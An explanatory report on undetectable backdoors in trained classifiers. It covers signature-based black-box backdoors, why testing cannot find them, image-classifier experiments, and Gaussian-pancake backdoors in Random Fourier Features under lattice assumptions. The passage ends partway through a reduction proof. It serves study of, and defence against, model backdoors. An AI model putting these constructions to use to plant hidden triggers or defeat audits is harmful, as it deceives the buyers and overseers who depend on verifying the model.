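# Undetectable backdoors in trained classifiers, and what a buyer can verify

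## What does the buyer of a trained classifier need to check?

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "approve" or "deny" for a loan application. Training one takes computing power and specialist knowledge, so many organisations pay another company to do it and then have to judge the model they receive. Research in cryptography since 2022 has shown that the buyer may be unable to determine some facts about such a model, including whether the seller planted a backdoor in it. A backdoor is a mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret change the model's output on inputs of their choice.

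*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. A bank hires a provider, "Snoogle", to train a model that takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount and outputs a decision. The bank tests the model on held-out applications, which Snoogle never saw, and counts the mistakes. This check is easy to run and would be hard for Snoogle to cheat. But suppose Snoogle can get any application approved by altering the last few digits of the requested amount, which it could sell as a "profile-cleaning" service. The held-out applications almost never contain the right digits by accident, so the bank's error count is the same as it would be for a model without the backdoor.

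The classifiers in this report are mostly neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that training usually begins with random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the network sorts the examples correctly. The random numbers that the training program uses, for the starting weights or for the order of the examples, are called the training randomness. A seller who controls these numbers can also control much else about the classifier.

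### Three claims about one model

Snoogle could make three claims about its model, as advertising or as warranties. It could claim that the model is accurate, meaning that it is right on, say, 99% of applications like the bank's. It could claim that the model is robust, meaning that no change to an input up to a stated size alters the model's answer. A seller can only claim this for particular inputs, or for a large share of them, because any useful loan model has to switch from "deny" to "approve" somewhere. Finally, Snoogle could claim that nobody planted a backdoor.

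The bank tested the model's claimed accuracy, which is an average over applications. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, defines the error as $\Pr[M(x) \neq y]$, the chance that the model $M$ gives the wrong label on a randomly drawn application $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The notes point out that a model can have a very low error and still fail on the particular inputs that someone cares about.

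One of the claims can be true while another is false. For example, suppose the bank's form has four money fields, and the robustness claim is that for 99% of applications, changing the cents in any one field does not change the classifier's answer.

- A model that denies everybody is perfectly robust and contains no backdoor. If 60% of applicants deserve a loan, it is right 40% of the time.
- An honestly trained model might pick up a quirk from its data. Perhaps most past requests ending in .99 came from a shop's instalment plan whose customers nearly always repaid, and the model now approves many doubtful requests that end that way. It is accurate and nobody planted anything, but the robustness claim is false.
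- A model from a dishonest seller might be accurate and indifferent to the cents in any one field, yet approve every application in which all four fields carry certain cents. Accuracy and robustness hold as stated, and the backdoor is there anyway.

The claims are not fully independent. If no input change of size $\gamma$ or less alters an answer, the classifier cannot have a backdoor that relies on changes that small. A buyer who could verify robustness at a large enough $\gamma$ would not need to look for that kind of backdoor. But undetectable backdoors also make robustness harder to verify.

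### Planted and natural weaknesses

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it, whether or not anyone planted the weakness. The .99 quirk produces them, but Choi and Wu (2026) argue in *Backdoors in ML Models*, notes from the same MIT course, that honest classifiers plausibly have a great many too. Suppose each input is a string of $n$ bits and the classifier is wrong on 1% of all strings. By an inequality of Michel Talagrand's, the share of strings more than $b$ bit-flips from any misclassified string is at most $e^{-b^2/n}/0.01$. For a form of 10,000 bits and $b = 300$, this is about 1.2%, so nearly 99% of forms are within 300 flips, or 3% of their length, of one that the model gets wrong. The argument assumes that the bits vary independently, which the fields of a real loan form don't, and it covers only most inputs. Even so, a buyer who finds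 an adversarial example has learned very little about the seller's honesty.

A planted backdoor depends on a secret key, which is used to turn an ordinary input into one that activates the backdoor. The trigger is the change to the input, or the pattern in it, that activates the backdoor. In a crude backdoor the key and the trigger are nearly the same, so anyone who sees one doctored form can copy its cents onto another. In a more refined backdoor the key produces a new trigger for each input, and an outsider can't use doctored forms to help make a new one, however many they see. Cryptographers call such a backdoor non-replicable. Natural adversarial examples don't depend on a secret key, and anyone with access to the classifier and patience can look for them.

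The planted changes can also be much smaller than those in natural adversarial examples. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, Goldwasser and colleagues give around $\sqrt{d}$ changes for natural adversarial examples and around $d^{\varepsilon}$ for planted ones, where $\varepsilon$ is small. With $d$ = 10,000 and $\varepsilon$ = 1/4, that would be 100 changes against 10, though these are growth rates with the constants left out, not measurements of any real attack.

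More important for a buyer, a seller can put a backdoor into a model that would have had no such weakness if trained honestly. Even if someone invented a training algorithm whose models provably had no adversarial examples, Snoogle could deliver a model in which every input has one, and the buyer could not feasibly distinguish it from the algorithm's genuine product by submitting inputs and reading outputs. For some families of models, Snoogle could even plant a backdoor while running the agreed program on the agreed data, by tampering only with the training randomness.

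The key does not always give its holder an advantage over outsiders. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) measures this advantage by backdoor strength, a ratio that compares the best result an efficient attacker can get without the key and the result the key gives. A strength above 1 means the key gives an advantage. The paper reports that one of the 2022 constructions scores below 1, so an efficient outsider can do better than the seller can with the key. A bank that received such a model would have a robustness problem, but Snoogle would not be the only one able to exploit it.

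### The definition

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor through algorithms. Write +1 for "approve" and −1 for "deny", and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution from which the bank's labelled applications come. The honest procedure is **Train**, which takes samples from $\mathcal{D}$ and returns a classifier $h$:

$$h \leftarrow \mathbf{Train}^{\mathcal{D}}(1^n)$$

The arrow indicates that the result depends on random numbers. The number $n$ is the security parameter, which sets the scale of the problem that protects the secret. The dishonest procedure, **Backdoor**, is also a training algorithm, but it returns two things, a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and a backdoor key $\mathsf{bk}$:

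$$(\tilde{h}, \mathsf{bk}) \leftarrow \mathbf{Backdoor}^{\mathcal{D}}(1^n)$$

Snoogle delivers $\tilde{h}$ and keeps $\mathsf{bk}$. The remaining algorithm, **Activate**, takes an input and the key and returns an altered input $x' = \mathbf{Activate}(x; \mathsf{bk})$ such that

$$\|x - x'\| \leq \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x).$$

In words, the altered application differs from the original by at most $\gamma$ but receives the opposite decision. This must hold for every $x$ in a stated set of inputs. In the strongest constructions, that set contains all inputs.

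Hiding the backdoor is a separate requirement. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to **Train** if, for every distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the classifiers that **Backdoor** returns are indistinguishable from those that **Train** returns. If **Train** returns accurate models, **Backdoor** must too, because otherwise an accuracy test would tell them apart. For the same reason, activated inputs must be vanishingly rare among ordinary applications. Snoogle's model therefore passes the bank's check.

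"Indistinguishable" is defined by a guessing game. In the version in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), a referee tosses a coin to decide whether to give an examiner a clean model or a backdoored one, and the examiner guesses which it is. The examiner's advantage is $|2\Pr[\text{correct}] - 1|$, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for always being right. Goldwasser and colleagues require every efficient examiner's advantage to be negligible, meaning that as $n$ grows it eventually falls below $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and every other such power. Choudhary and colleagues use the same word for a weaker requirement, that this advantage shrink towards zero.

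The definition allows **Backdoor** to interfere with data, code, random numbers or weights, and this breadth matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers can reach the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Such an attacker cannot get the advantage over a defender that a cryptographic key would give. If the training procedure learns the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to learn it too. Snoogle is not restricted in this way because it controls all of training.

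### What the examiner can see

How hard a backdoor is to detect depends on what the examiner is allowed to see. In the scheme of Goldwasser and colleagues, the bank in the example had the least access, because it saw only the overall error rate. An examiner with black-box access can submit any input and read the output before choosing the next input. An examiner with white-box access has the full description of the model, including every weight, and in the usual formulation the training data as well. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that undetectability against white-box examiners is strictly the stronger guarantee, since they can run every black-box test and also inspect the model itself.

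Quanta Magazine describes a typical customer for each kind of access. With black-box access, a company with no machine-learning staff hands over its data, doesn't specify what sort of network it wants, and tests the result from outside. With white-box access, a company that knows exactly which network and training procedure it wants, and lacks only the computers, opens the model and studies it. The 2022 results apply to both. Digital signatures make black-box undetectable backdoors possible in any classifier, while the white-box proofs cover only certain simple networks built on random features.

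### What "hard" means here

These results are conditional, usually on some problem being "hard under a standard cryptographic assumption". A problem is hard if no efficient algorithm, however clever, solves it with more than a negligible chance of success. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Exhaustive search is not efficient, because each extra bit in a secret doubles the work. A 128-bit secret has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion of them per second would need around $10^{19}$ years to try them all.

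Cryptographers assume that the underlying problems are hard, but nobody has proved it. They instead prove a reduction, which shows that anyone with an efficient detector for the backdoor could convert it into an efficient solver for the underlying problem. So if the problem is hard, no efficient detector exists, including any that nobody has thought of yet, which testing against existing scanners could not establish.

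The evidence that a backdoor is undetectable is only as strong as the evidence that the underlying problem is hard. The black-box result assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Practically all cryptography assumes this too. One of the white-box results assumes that it is hard to find unusually short steps between points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Bogdanov and colleagues argue that lattice assumptions have had intense scrutiny because the new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers depend on them. A bank that relies on detecting this kind of backdoor is in effect relying on breaking that encryption. However, the proofs are asymptotic, so they only describe what happens as $n$ grows. Working out whether a backdoor can feasibly be detected in a model of a particular size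 takes a separate calculation.

All of this is computational undetectability, which limits the examiner to efficient algorithms. Statistical undetectability removes that limit and requires that **Train** and **Backdoor** produce nearly the same probability distribution over models. The usual measure of the difference is total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two procedures assign to any one set of models. If the distance is 0.01, an examiner with unlimited computing power wins the guessing game at most 50.5% of the time.

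Bogdanov and colleagues achieve this for a class of deep networks, with a backdoor that works in the opposite direction. Its key produces invariance-based adversarial examples, which are pairs of very different inputs that the model maps to almost the same output. Alam and Saalmann define backdoors in general this way for a classifier with two possible answers, but almost any such classifier meets the condition. A bank that approves half its applicants, for example, gives the same decision to many dissimilar people. The condition is restrictive only when the output is more detailed, such as the list of numbers that a face-matching system compares.

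If a backdoor is statistically undetectable, honest and backdoored models follow nearly the same distribution. Honest models must then nearly always contain the same weakness, because otherwise an examiner with unlimited time could try every input and see the difference. The dishonest seller differs from the honest one only in knowing where the weakness is.

### Undetectable compared with what?

A backdoor is undetectable only with respect to a named honest training procedure, **Train**, so the strength of the result depends on what **Train** produces. A seller has few places to hide a backdoor in plain, well-understood networks, but if **Train** already produces strange ones, hiding is easier and the theorem means less to a buyer. Bogdanov and colleagues raise this objection to a later white-box construction in which even the honest models have to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

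Choudhary and colleagues stretch the comparison further. They start from a finished image classifier, and no formula describes the distribution of such a model's weights. So they compare the backdoored model with copies of the clean one that have random noise added to their weights, too little to change any answer. These copies need not resemble the output of any real training procedure. The researchers justify this by arguing that a sound detector must pass every clean model, noisy or not, which seems right for a detector of backdoors. But if a buyer paid for the output of one particular procedure, unexplained noise in the weights is a departure from what was ordered, and the proof does not establish whether an examiner could notice it. The bank that asked Snoogle only for "a good loan model" has no such standard to apply.

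## Can tests of inputs and outputs reveal a backdoor?

The simplest black-box test is to run the classifier on random inputs and count its mistakes. This can show that the classifier is rarely wrong, but it can't rule out a carefully built backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, choosing the inputs more cleverly doesn't help either.

### What random tests establish

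Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share $p$ of inputs. The chance that $n$ independent random tests turn up no error is $(1-p)^n$. If the buyer runs $n$ tests and sees no error, any $p$ that makes this chance smaller than 5% is implausible. The boundary is where $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ when $p$ is small, this works out to

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

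After $n$ tests without an error, the buyer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 10,000 such tests the bound is 0.03%, so a bank that decides a million applications a year could still make up to 300 mistakes a year.

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, use the same calculation to plan tests of age-estimation software for shop tills, where the serious mistake is to pass a customer who is under age. To show with confidence $c$ that the error rate is below $p$, a tester needs

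$$n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

tests without a failure. At 95% confidence, this is about 60 tests for an error rate below 5%, 600 for 0.5% and 1,500 for 0.2%. The researchers treat the formula as a rule of thumb, because it assumes that every face is equally likely to fool the software, which isn't true of real age estimators.

The bound also assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in later use. An applicant who has paid for Snoogle's profile-cleaning service breaks this assumption. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how much this matters. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test inputs that activate the backdoor, $\delta$ the share of inputs that activate it in later use, and $L$ the extra loss on each activated input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Now take a safe model and an unsafe one that differ only on activated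 inputs. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the average loss in later use from $n$ random tests, for at least one of these models the estimate will be off by an average of at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If 10% of later applications are activated, $L$ is 1, and $\varepsilon$ is practically zero, then the error is at least 2.5 percentage points. Running a million tests instead of 10,000 would not lower that minimum.

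When activating inputs are merely uncommon, patience is enough. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.001, a tester needs 1,000 random inputs on average to hit the first one, and 2,996 for a 95% chance of at least one hit. But a backdoor can be far rarer than that. If one input in $2^{256}$ activates it, the chance that 10,000 random tests include such an input is at most

$$\frac{10{,}000}{2^{256}} \approx 10^{-73}.$$

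The bank would need around $3 \times 10^{77}$ tests for a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor. The $3/n$ bound is still correct, since the error rate on random applications is below 0.03%.

### A backdoor from a checksum

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoor this rare need not be hard for Snoogle to use. They start with a simple version based on a checksum, which is a small calculation on the digits of an input, like the one that catches mistyped card numbers.

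Imagine an application coded as twelve bits, in three groups of four. Snoogle secretly picks a random pattern of odd and even, say "odd, even, odd". If the number of 1s is odd in the first group, even in the second and odd in the third, the classifier returns the answer that one particular bit of the application specifies, instead of its own decision. Otherwise it works normally. Any given application has a 1/8 chance of matching the pattern by accident, but Snoogle can make any application match by flipping one bit in each group that is wrong, at most three bits in total.

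With $k$ groups, the chance of an accidental match is $2^{-k}$, and Snoogle has to change at most $k$ bits, plus one to choose the answer. At $k = 256$, an accident is as unlikely as in the calculation above, and Snoogle changes at most 257 bits. Because the chance comes from the randomness of the secret pattern, it is the same for any application the bank chooses in advance to test.

The checksum has a different weakness. Anyone who opens the model can read its secret pattern and use it. A large enough collection of activated forms would also reveal the pattern.

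### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature is a string of bits that shows who approved a message. The signer uses a secret signing key to turn a message into a signature. Anyone with the matching verification key, which can be public, can check whether the signature belongs to the message. In a secure scheme, nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice.

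In the full construction, the classifier checks for a signature instead of a checksum. Divide each input into three parts $(w, y, \sigma)$, where $w$ is most of the application, $y$ is a single bit and $\sigma$ is a stretch of $k$ bits with room for a signature. If $h$ is the honest classifier, the backdoored one is

$$\tilde{h}(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y) \\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

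The backdoor key is the signing key. To get an application approved, Snoogle sets $y$ to 0, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into $\sigma$. This changes at most $k+1$ bits. The two classifiers give the same answer on any form without a valid signature, which in practice means every form that Snoogle hasn't prepared.

Unlike with the checksum, reading the code isn't enough to trigger this backdoor. The classifier has to contain the verification key, so an engineer who reads the checking code can learn exactly which condition activates the backdoor. They still can't meet that condition, because the key only lets them check signatures, not make them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that even with a full description of the model, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which $\tilde{h}$ and $h$ differ. A buyer who has found the check may therefore have no input that triggers it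 to show as evidence.

### Why a successful tester would be a forger

The theorem is that if one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. This weak assumption is enough because cryptographers know how to build secure signatures from any one-way function. The theorem covers every training procedure because Snoogle adds the signature check to a finished classifier and doesn't need the training data.

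The proof of undetectability is short. Suppose some efficient tester $T$ could tell $\tilde{h}$ from $h$ by submitting inputs. The two classifiers agree on every input without a valid signature, so $T$ learns nothing useful until it submits an input that has one. This means that

$$\left|\Pr[T^{h} = 1] - \Pr[T^{\tilde{h}} = 1]\right| \leq \Pr[T \text{ submits a validly signed input}],$$

where $T^{h} = 1$ means that $T$ guesses "backdoored" after testing $h$, and similarly for $\tilde{h}$.

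Suppose a forger has someone's verification key and wants to fake that person's signature. The forger trains a classifier, adds a check that uses this key, runs $T$ on the result, and checks each input $T$ submits for a valid signature. If an input contains one, the forger has a signed message that the signer never signed. The forger succeeds at least as often as $T$ tells the classifiers apart. In a secure scheme the forger's chance of success is negligible, so $T$'s advantage is too.

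### Searching for failures instead of sampling

Serious testers use adversarial testing rather than relying on random inputs. They look for failures deliberately and use each answer to choose the next input. One common method is to make a small change to an input, keep it if the model becomes less confident in its answer, and repeat. This can find natural adversarial examples that random sampling would practically never hit, so it seems reasonable to hope it would also find planted ones.

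This kind of search needs feedback on whether it is getting closer, and the signature construction provides none. A form whose signature is wrong in a single bit gets the same answer that $h$ would give, including the same confidence score if the model reports one, so the tester can't tell that they were close. The proof above also doesn't depend on how $T$ chooses its inputs, so it applies to random sampling, adversarial search and any other efficient strategy.

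Srivastava gives a related bound that doesn't depend on cryptography. Suppose the seller picks the set of activating inputs at random, so that each input has probability $\varepsilon$ of belonging to it and earlier misses reveal nothing about the next input. Then $n$ tests hit the set with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, however the tester chooses them. The same limit applies to the checksum, since each failed test rules out at most one of the $2^k$ possible patterns. With $k$ = 256, 10,000 tests have at most a $10^{-73}$ chance of success, whether they are chosen cleverly or at random. This worst-case result concerns sets designed to defeat a search, so adversarial testing may still find weaknesses that nobody designed.

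A tester can do better if they reliably know what kind of classifier they are testing. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, study an outsider who wants to certify robustness by queries alone. One query shows whether the classifier is right on a labelled example, but finding out whether some nearby input changes the answer may take many more. A finite number of well-chosen queries is enough to certify robustness for some families of classifiers, but no finite number is enough for others, including some simple ones. The bank can't benefit from the favourable cases, because it only has Snoogle's word for which family the model belongs to.

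Exhaustive testing works if the seller can alter only a small part of the input. In the loan example, Snoogle changed only the last few digits of the requested amount. With four digits, each application has 10,000 variants, and the bank can submit them all and see whether the answer changes. A secure signature has too many variants to test, because it takes up hundreds of bits. Snoogle must be able to overwrite that many bits without anyone noticing, so Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the input is longer than the signature. A photograph easily has enough of these bits, but a short loan form might not.

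### Non-replicability

A customer of the profile-cleaning service who receives an activated form might try to make others. Copying the signature onto someone else's application fails because the signature is valid only for the original $w$ and $y$. Non-replicability is a stronger guarantee that covers every efficient way of learning from activated inputs.

The definition compares two attackers who both have the backdoored model. One can also request activated versions of any inputs. Both try to produce a pair of nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker with this help, some efficient attacker without it has at most a negligibly lower chance of success.

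Goldwasser and colleagues use a comparison because the honest classifier may also have adversarial examples, so a definition that required attackers to find no adversarial examples might be impossible to satisfy. They also don't let the attacker reuse an activated input it was given, because the attacker could pair that input with a slightly different ordinary one and present the pair as a new discovery.

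The signature backdoor meets the definition because an attacker without help can imitate one with help. The unhelped attacker generates a fresh pair of keys, replaces Snoogle's verification key in the model with the new one, and runs the helped attacker's method on this altered model. Whenever the method requests an activated input, the unhelped attacker can make one with the new signing key. The pair of inputs that the method produces can't depend on a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery, so it must exploit a weakness that the honest classifier $h$ already had. The pair therefore works on Snoogle's model too.

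For Snoogle, this protects the business. A customer can submit the same activated form again, but can't start selling activated forms to other people.

### Limits of the construction

The theorem is about testing a model from outside. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who opens the model, and they acknowledge that such a person may be able to detect it. They show that some lattice-based signature schemes can run as a network only four layers deep. This would look more like an ordinary trained network than a general-purpose checking program would, but they could not prove that it makes the check undetectable. They left open whether any backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

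The construction also requires a seller who can alter the model's structure, because the signature check is an extra component that runs alongside the honest classifier. A seller who can only tamper with the training data or the random numbers can't add it. The bank could make the seller's job harder by specifying the exact layers and connections it wants and comparing the delivered model with the order. Further training by the bank would not remove most natural versions of the signature check.

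### Cryptographic backdoors in image classifiers

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) tried the idea on real image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*. They attached a signature check to ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and tested it on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). To activate the backdoor, they hid a signed message in the pixels without visibly changing the picture.

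| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, ordinary images | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| Backdoored model, signature in the wrong place | 92.29% | 80.11% |
| Backdoored model, valid signature | 0.80% | 1.03% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so 0.80% means the check was steering the model to wrong answers, as intended. These results fit the theory, but they aren't a strong test of undetectability, which depends on the security of the signature scheme. On undetectability, the experiment confirms only that the added check didn't affect normal accuracy.

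Ngo and colleagues assumed that the attacker's images reach the model unprocessed, and they found that misplacing the hidden data by even one pixel stopped the backdoor from working. A buyer who resizes or compresses every incoming image would therefore probably disable this version, even without knowing that it existed. The hidden signature must also fit in the image. One of the two signature schemes produces 512-bit signatures, which fit in a CIFAR-10 picture. The other, Dilithium2, is meant to withstand quantum computers and needs about 19,000 bits. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 colour values, so they could use Dilithium2 only on ImageNet.

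The check was also slow. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as a normal ResNet-18 classification. The published procedure runs this extraction on every image, whether or not the image activates the backdoor. The proof of undetectability assumes that the tester sees only the answers, so it doesn't rule out detection by timing. A buyer who knew how long a ResNet-18 without a backdoor takes on the same hardware might notice the delay. Ngo and colleagues expect that parallel processing and faster methods of hiding data would reduce the delay, which was already smaller relative to classification time for larger networks.

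They also propose three protective uses for the same mechanism:

- **Watermarking.** The owner of a model prepares a set of images with deliberately wrong labels and gives an auditor valid signatures for them. With the signatures, the model reproduced the wrong labels 100% of the time. Without them, it matched 14% on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. The auditor can use this to confirm whose model a suspected copy is.
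- **User authentication.** The model gives useful answers only to people with a valid key. With the wrong key, accuracy fell to 9.91% on CIFAR-10 and 0.09% on ImageNet, which is about as good as guessing.
- **Tracing leaks.** Each customer gets a copy that responds to their own key with its own set of labels. In a simulation with 100 customers, each copy matched its own labels perfectly and never matched another customer's on more than 23% of the images.

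All three uses depend on the other party having only black-box access. Someone who steals the model file and can open it could find the check and remove it, just as a bank could with Snoogle's. The watermark also doesn't stop a rival from training a new model on the original's answers.

These uses make it harder for a buyer to interpret a signature check found in a model. The check in a watermarked model works in nearly the same way as Snoogle's, and both override the classifier's answers when they receive a valid signature. Finding one shows that somebody can control some of the model's outputs, but an honest seller might have put it there to protect its property.

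## Can inspecting the weights reveal a backdoor?

An engineer who inspects a model can find an added signature check, but Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a backdoor that adds no component. The seller runs the agreed training program on the agreed data, and the finished classifier has exactly the layers the buyer ordered. The seller changes only the first layer's random numbers, drawing them from a different distribution than the agreed one. If a certain lattice problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can detect this change, even with access to every weight and all the training data.

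The proof covers only what Alam and Saalmann call "a limited class of models". The main example is a method called Random Fourier Features.

### Random Fourier Features

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the input by whether the total is positive or negative. It is quick to train, but it can only separate classes that lie on two sides of a flat boundary. In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed a way around this limit that takes little computation. Their method first passes the input through many random wave-shaped functions, called features, and then trains a linear classifier on the results.

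Let the input $x$ be a list of $d$ numbers. For each feature, the program draws a list $g_i$ of $d$ random numbers from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It also draws a random offset $b_i$ between 0 and 1. The phase of the feature is $\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i$, where $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ means that the program multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products. The feature is the cosine of this phase, measured in full turns. With $m$ features and trained weights $w_i$, the classifier is

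$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right),$$

where sgn is +1 for a positive total and −1 for a negative one.

This is a neural network with one hidden layer of $m$ cosine units. Training determines only the $w_i$, while the $g_i$ and $b_i$ keep the values the program drew. The method works because the cosines can be used to measure how close two inputs are. If $x$ and $x'$ are a distance $r$ apart, the average of $2\cos(\cdot)\cos(\cdot)$ over many features approaches $e^{-2\pi^2 r^2}$, which is 1 for identical inputs and 0.007 for inputs half a unit apart.

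A buyer who opens such a model expects the first layer to look like noise, so it is a good place to hide something.

### A key that reverses every cosine

Snoogle starts by choosing a backdoor key $\mathsf{bk}$, a list of $d$ numbers that are mostly zero. It then draws each $g_i$ from a special distribution, under which $\langle g_i, \mathsf{bk}\rangle$ is almost always very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 3.5 or −1.5. More precisely, there is nearly always a whole number $k$ with

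$$\left|\langle g_i, \mathsf{bk}\rangle - \left(k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right| \leq \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a small tolerance that Snoogle picks. Everything else follows the honest procedure.

To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds the key to the input, so $x' = x + \mathsf{bk}$. This shifts the phase of every feature by about half a turn plus some number of whole turns. The whole turns don't change the cosine, and the half turn reverses its sign. For example, a phase of 0.10 turns is an angle of 36°, and cos(36°) = 0.81. If the key shifts it by $\langle g_i, \mathsf{bk}\rangle$ = 2.5 turns, the new phase is 2.60, which is equivalent to 0.60 or 216°, and cos(216°) = −0.81.

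The table shows a toy classifier with three features.

| Weight | Phase before | Cosine before | Phase after | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.60 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.31 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.35 | −0.59 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.72** | | **−0.72** |

The total changes sign whatever the weights are, so Snoogle can plant the key before training begins and then train honestly. The key reverses the classifier's decision, turning a denial into an approval or an approval into a denial, so Snoogle can't choose the answer as it can with the signature backdoor.

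The half-turns are slightly inexact, and the errors add up. If the trained weights have a total length of 1, Goldwasser and colleagues bound the combined error by about $\sqrt{m}\,\tau$, so the backdoor works on inputs whose weighted total is further from zero than that. Their theorem assumes that, after training, every valid input has a weighted total at least a small distance from zero. If this is true of only some inputs, the guarantee covers only those.

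The key changes $s$ entries of the input and has length $2\sqrt{s}$. In the theorem, $s$ can be any fixed root of $d$. For an input of 10,000 numbers, the square root gives a key that changes 100 entries and has length 20, while the fourth root gives one that changes 10 entries and has length 6.3.

### Why the first layer still looks random

Each $g_i$ can be pictured as a point in space. An honest trainer's points form a round cloud that is dense in the middle and thins out evenly in all directions. Snoogle's points form almost the same cloud, but they lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to the key. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

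With a key of length 6.3, the layers are 0.16 standard deviations apart, so about 38 of them fit within three standard deviations of the cloud's center. The number of points in each layer follows the bell curve, so even along the secret direction the cloud has the right overall shape and spread. From most other angles, the layers blur together completely. An examiner who plots the individual weights sees a bell curve, and searching for directions with unusual spread reveals nothing, though an examiner who knew the key could see the layers at once.

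### Continuous Learning With Errors

The proof that nobody can find the layers efficiently without the key assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) is hard to solve. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced CLWE in 2021.

The solver receives many pairs $(y, z)$. Each $y$ is a list of $s$ random Gaussian numbers, and each $z$ is a number between 0 and 1. There are two possibilities:

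- The numbers $z$ are uniformly random and have nothing to do with $y$.
- There is a hidden direction $u$ of length 1, and every pair satisfies

$$z = \kappa\langle y, u\rangle + e \pmod 1.$$

Here $\kappa$ is a known scale of at least $2\sqrt{s}$, $e$ is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. For instance, if $\kappa\langle y,u\rangle$ is 2.70 and the error is 0.01, then $z$ is 0.71. The solver must decide which possibility is true.

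If the solver had the full value, such as 2.70, for each pair, ordinary algebra would recover $u$ from $s$ pairs. Without the whole-number part, the solver can't tell how many times $\kappa\langle y,u\rangle$ wrapped around, and the error prevents exact calculations with the fractional part.

The pancakes come from the same problem. Keeping only the pairs in which $z$ is close to 1/2 leaves lists $y$ for which $\kappa\langle y,u\rangle$ is close to a half-integer. These lists form the layers Snoogle needs, with $\kappa u$ as the key. Bruna and colleagues had proved that the layered cloud is hard to recognise when $z$ is close to 0, and Goldwasser and colleagues adapted that proof to $z$ close to 1/2.

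Bruna and colleagues also showed that an efficient CLWE solver would give an efficient way to find unusually short vectors in any lattice, including the hardest ones. This is a stronger reason to think CLWE is hard than the fact that nobody has yet solved typical random examples. Michael Collins and colleagues explain in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that the original argument needed a quantum computer to turn a CLWE solver into a lattice solver. In 2022 Neekon Vafa, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and others gave a simpler argument that works with ordinary computers and starts from Learning With Errors, the older whole-number version of CLWE.

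Goldwasser and colleagues also cite evidence that doesn't depend on lattice problems. Earlier proofs show that a broad family of statistical methods, those that use only averages over the data, fails on closely related layered distributions. However, an examiner with unlimited time could identify the hidden direction from a reasonable number of vectors, so the backdoor is computationally but not statistically undetectable.

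### Turning a detector into a solver

Suppose a company sells a scanner that can distinguish Snoogle's models from honest Fourier-feature models noticeably better than by guessing. A cryptographer could use it to recognise pancakes. The cryptographer starts with $m$ mystery vectors, which are either all Gaussian or all layered along some unknown direction, and then does the following:

1. Put the mystery vectors into the first layer as $g_1, \dots, g_m$, and draw the offsets $b_i$ at random.
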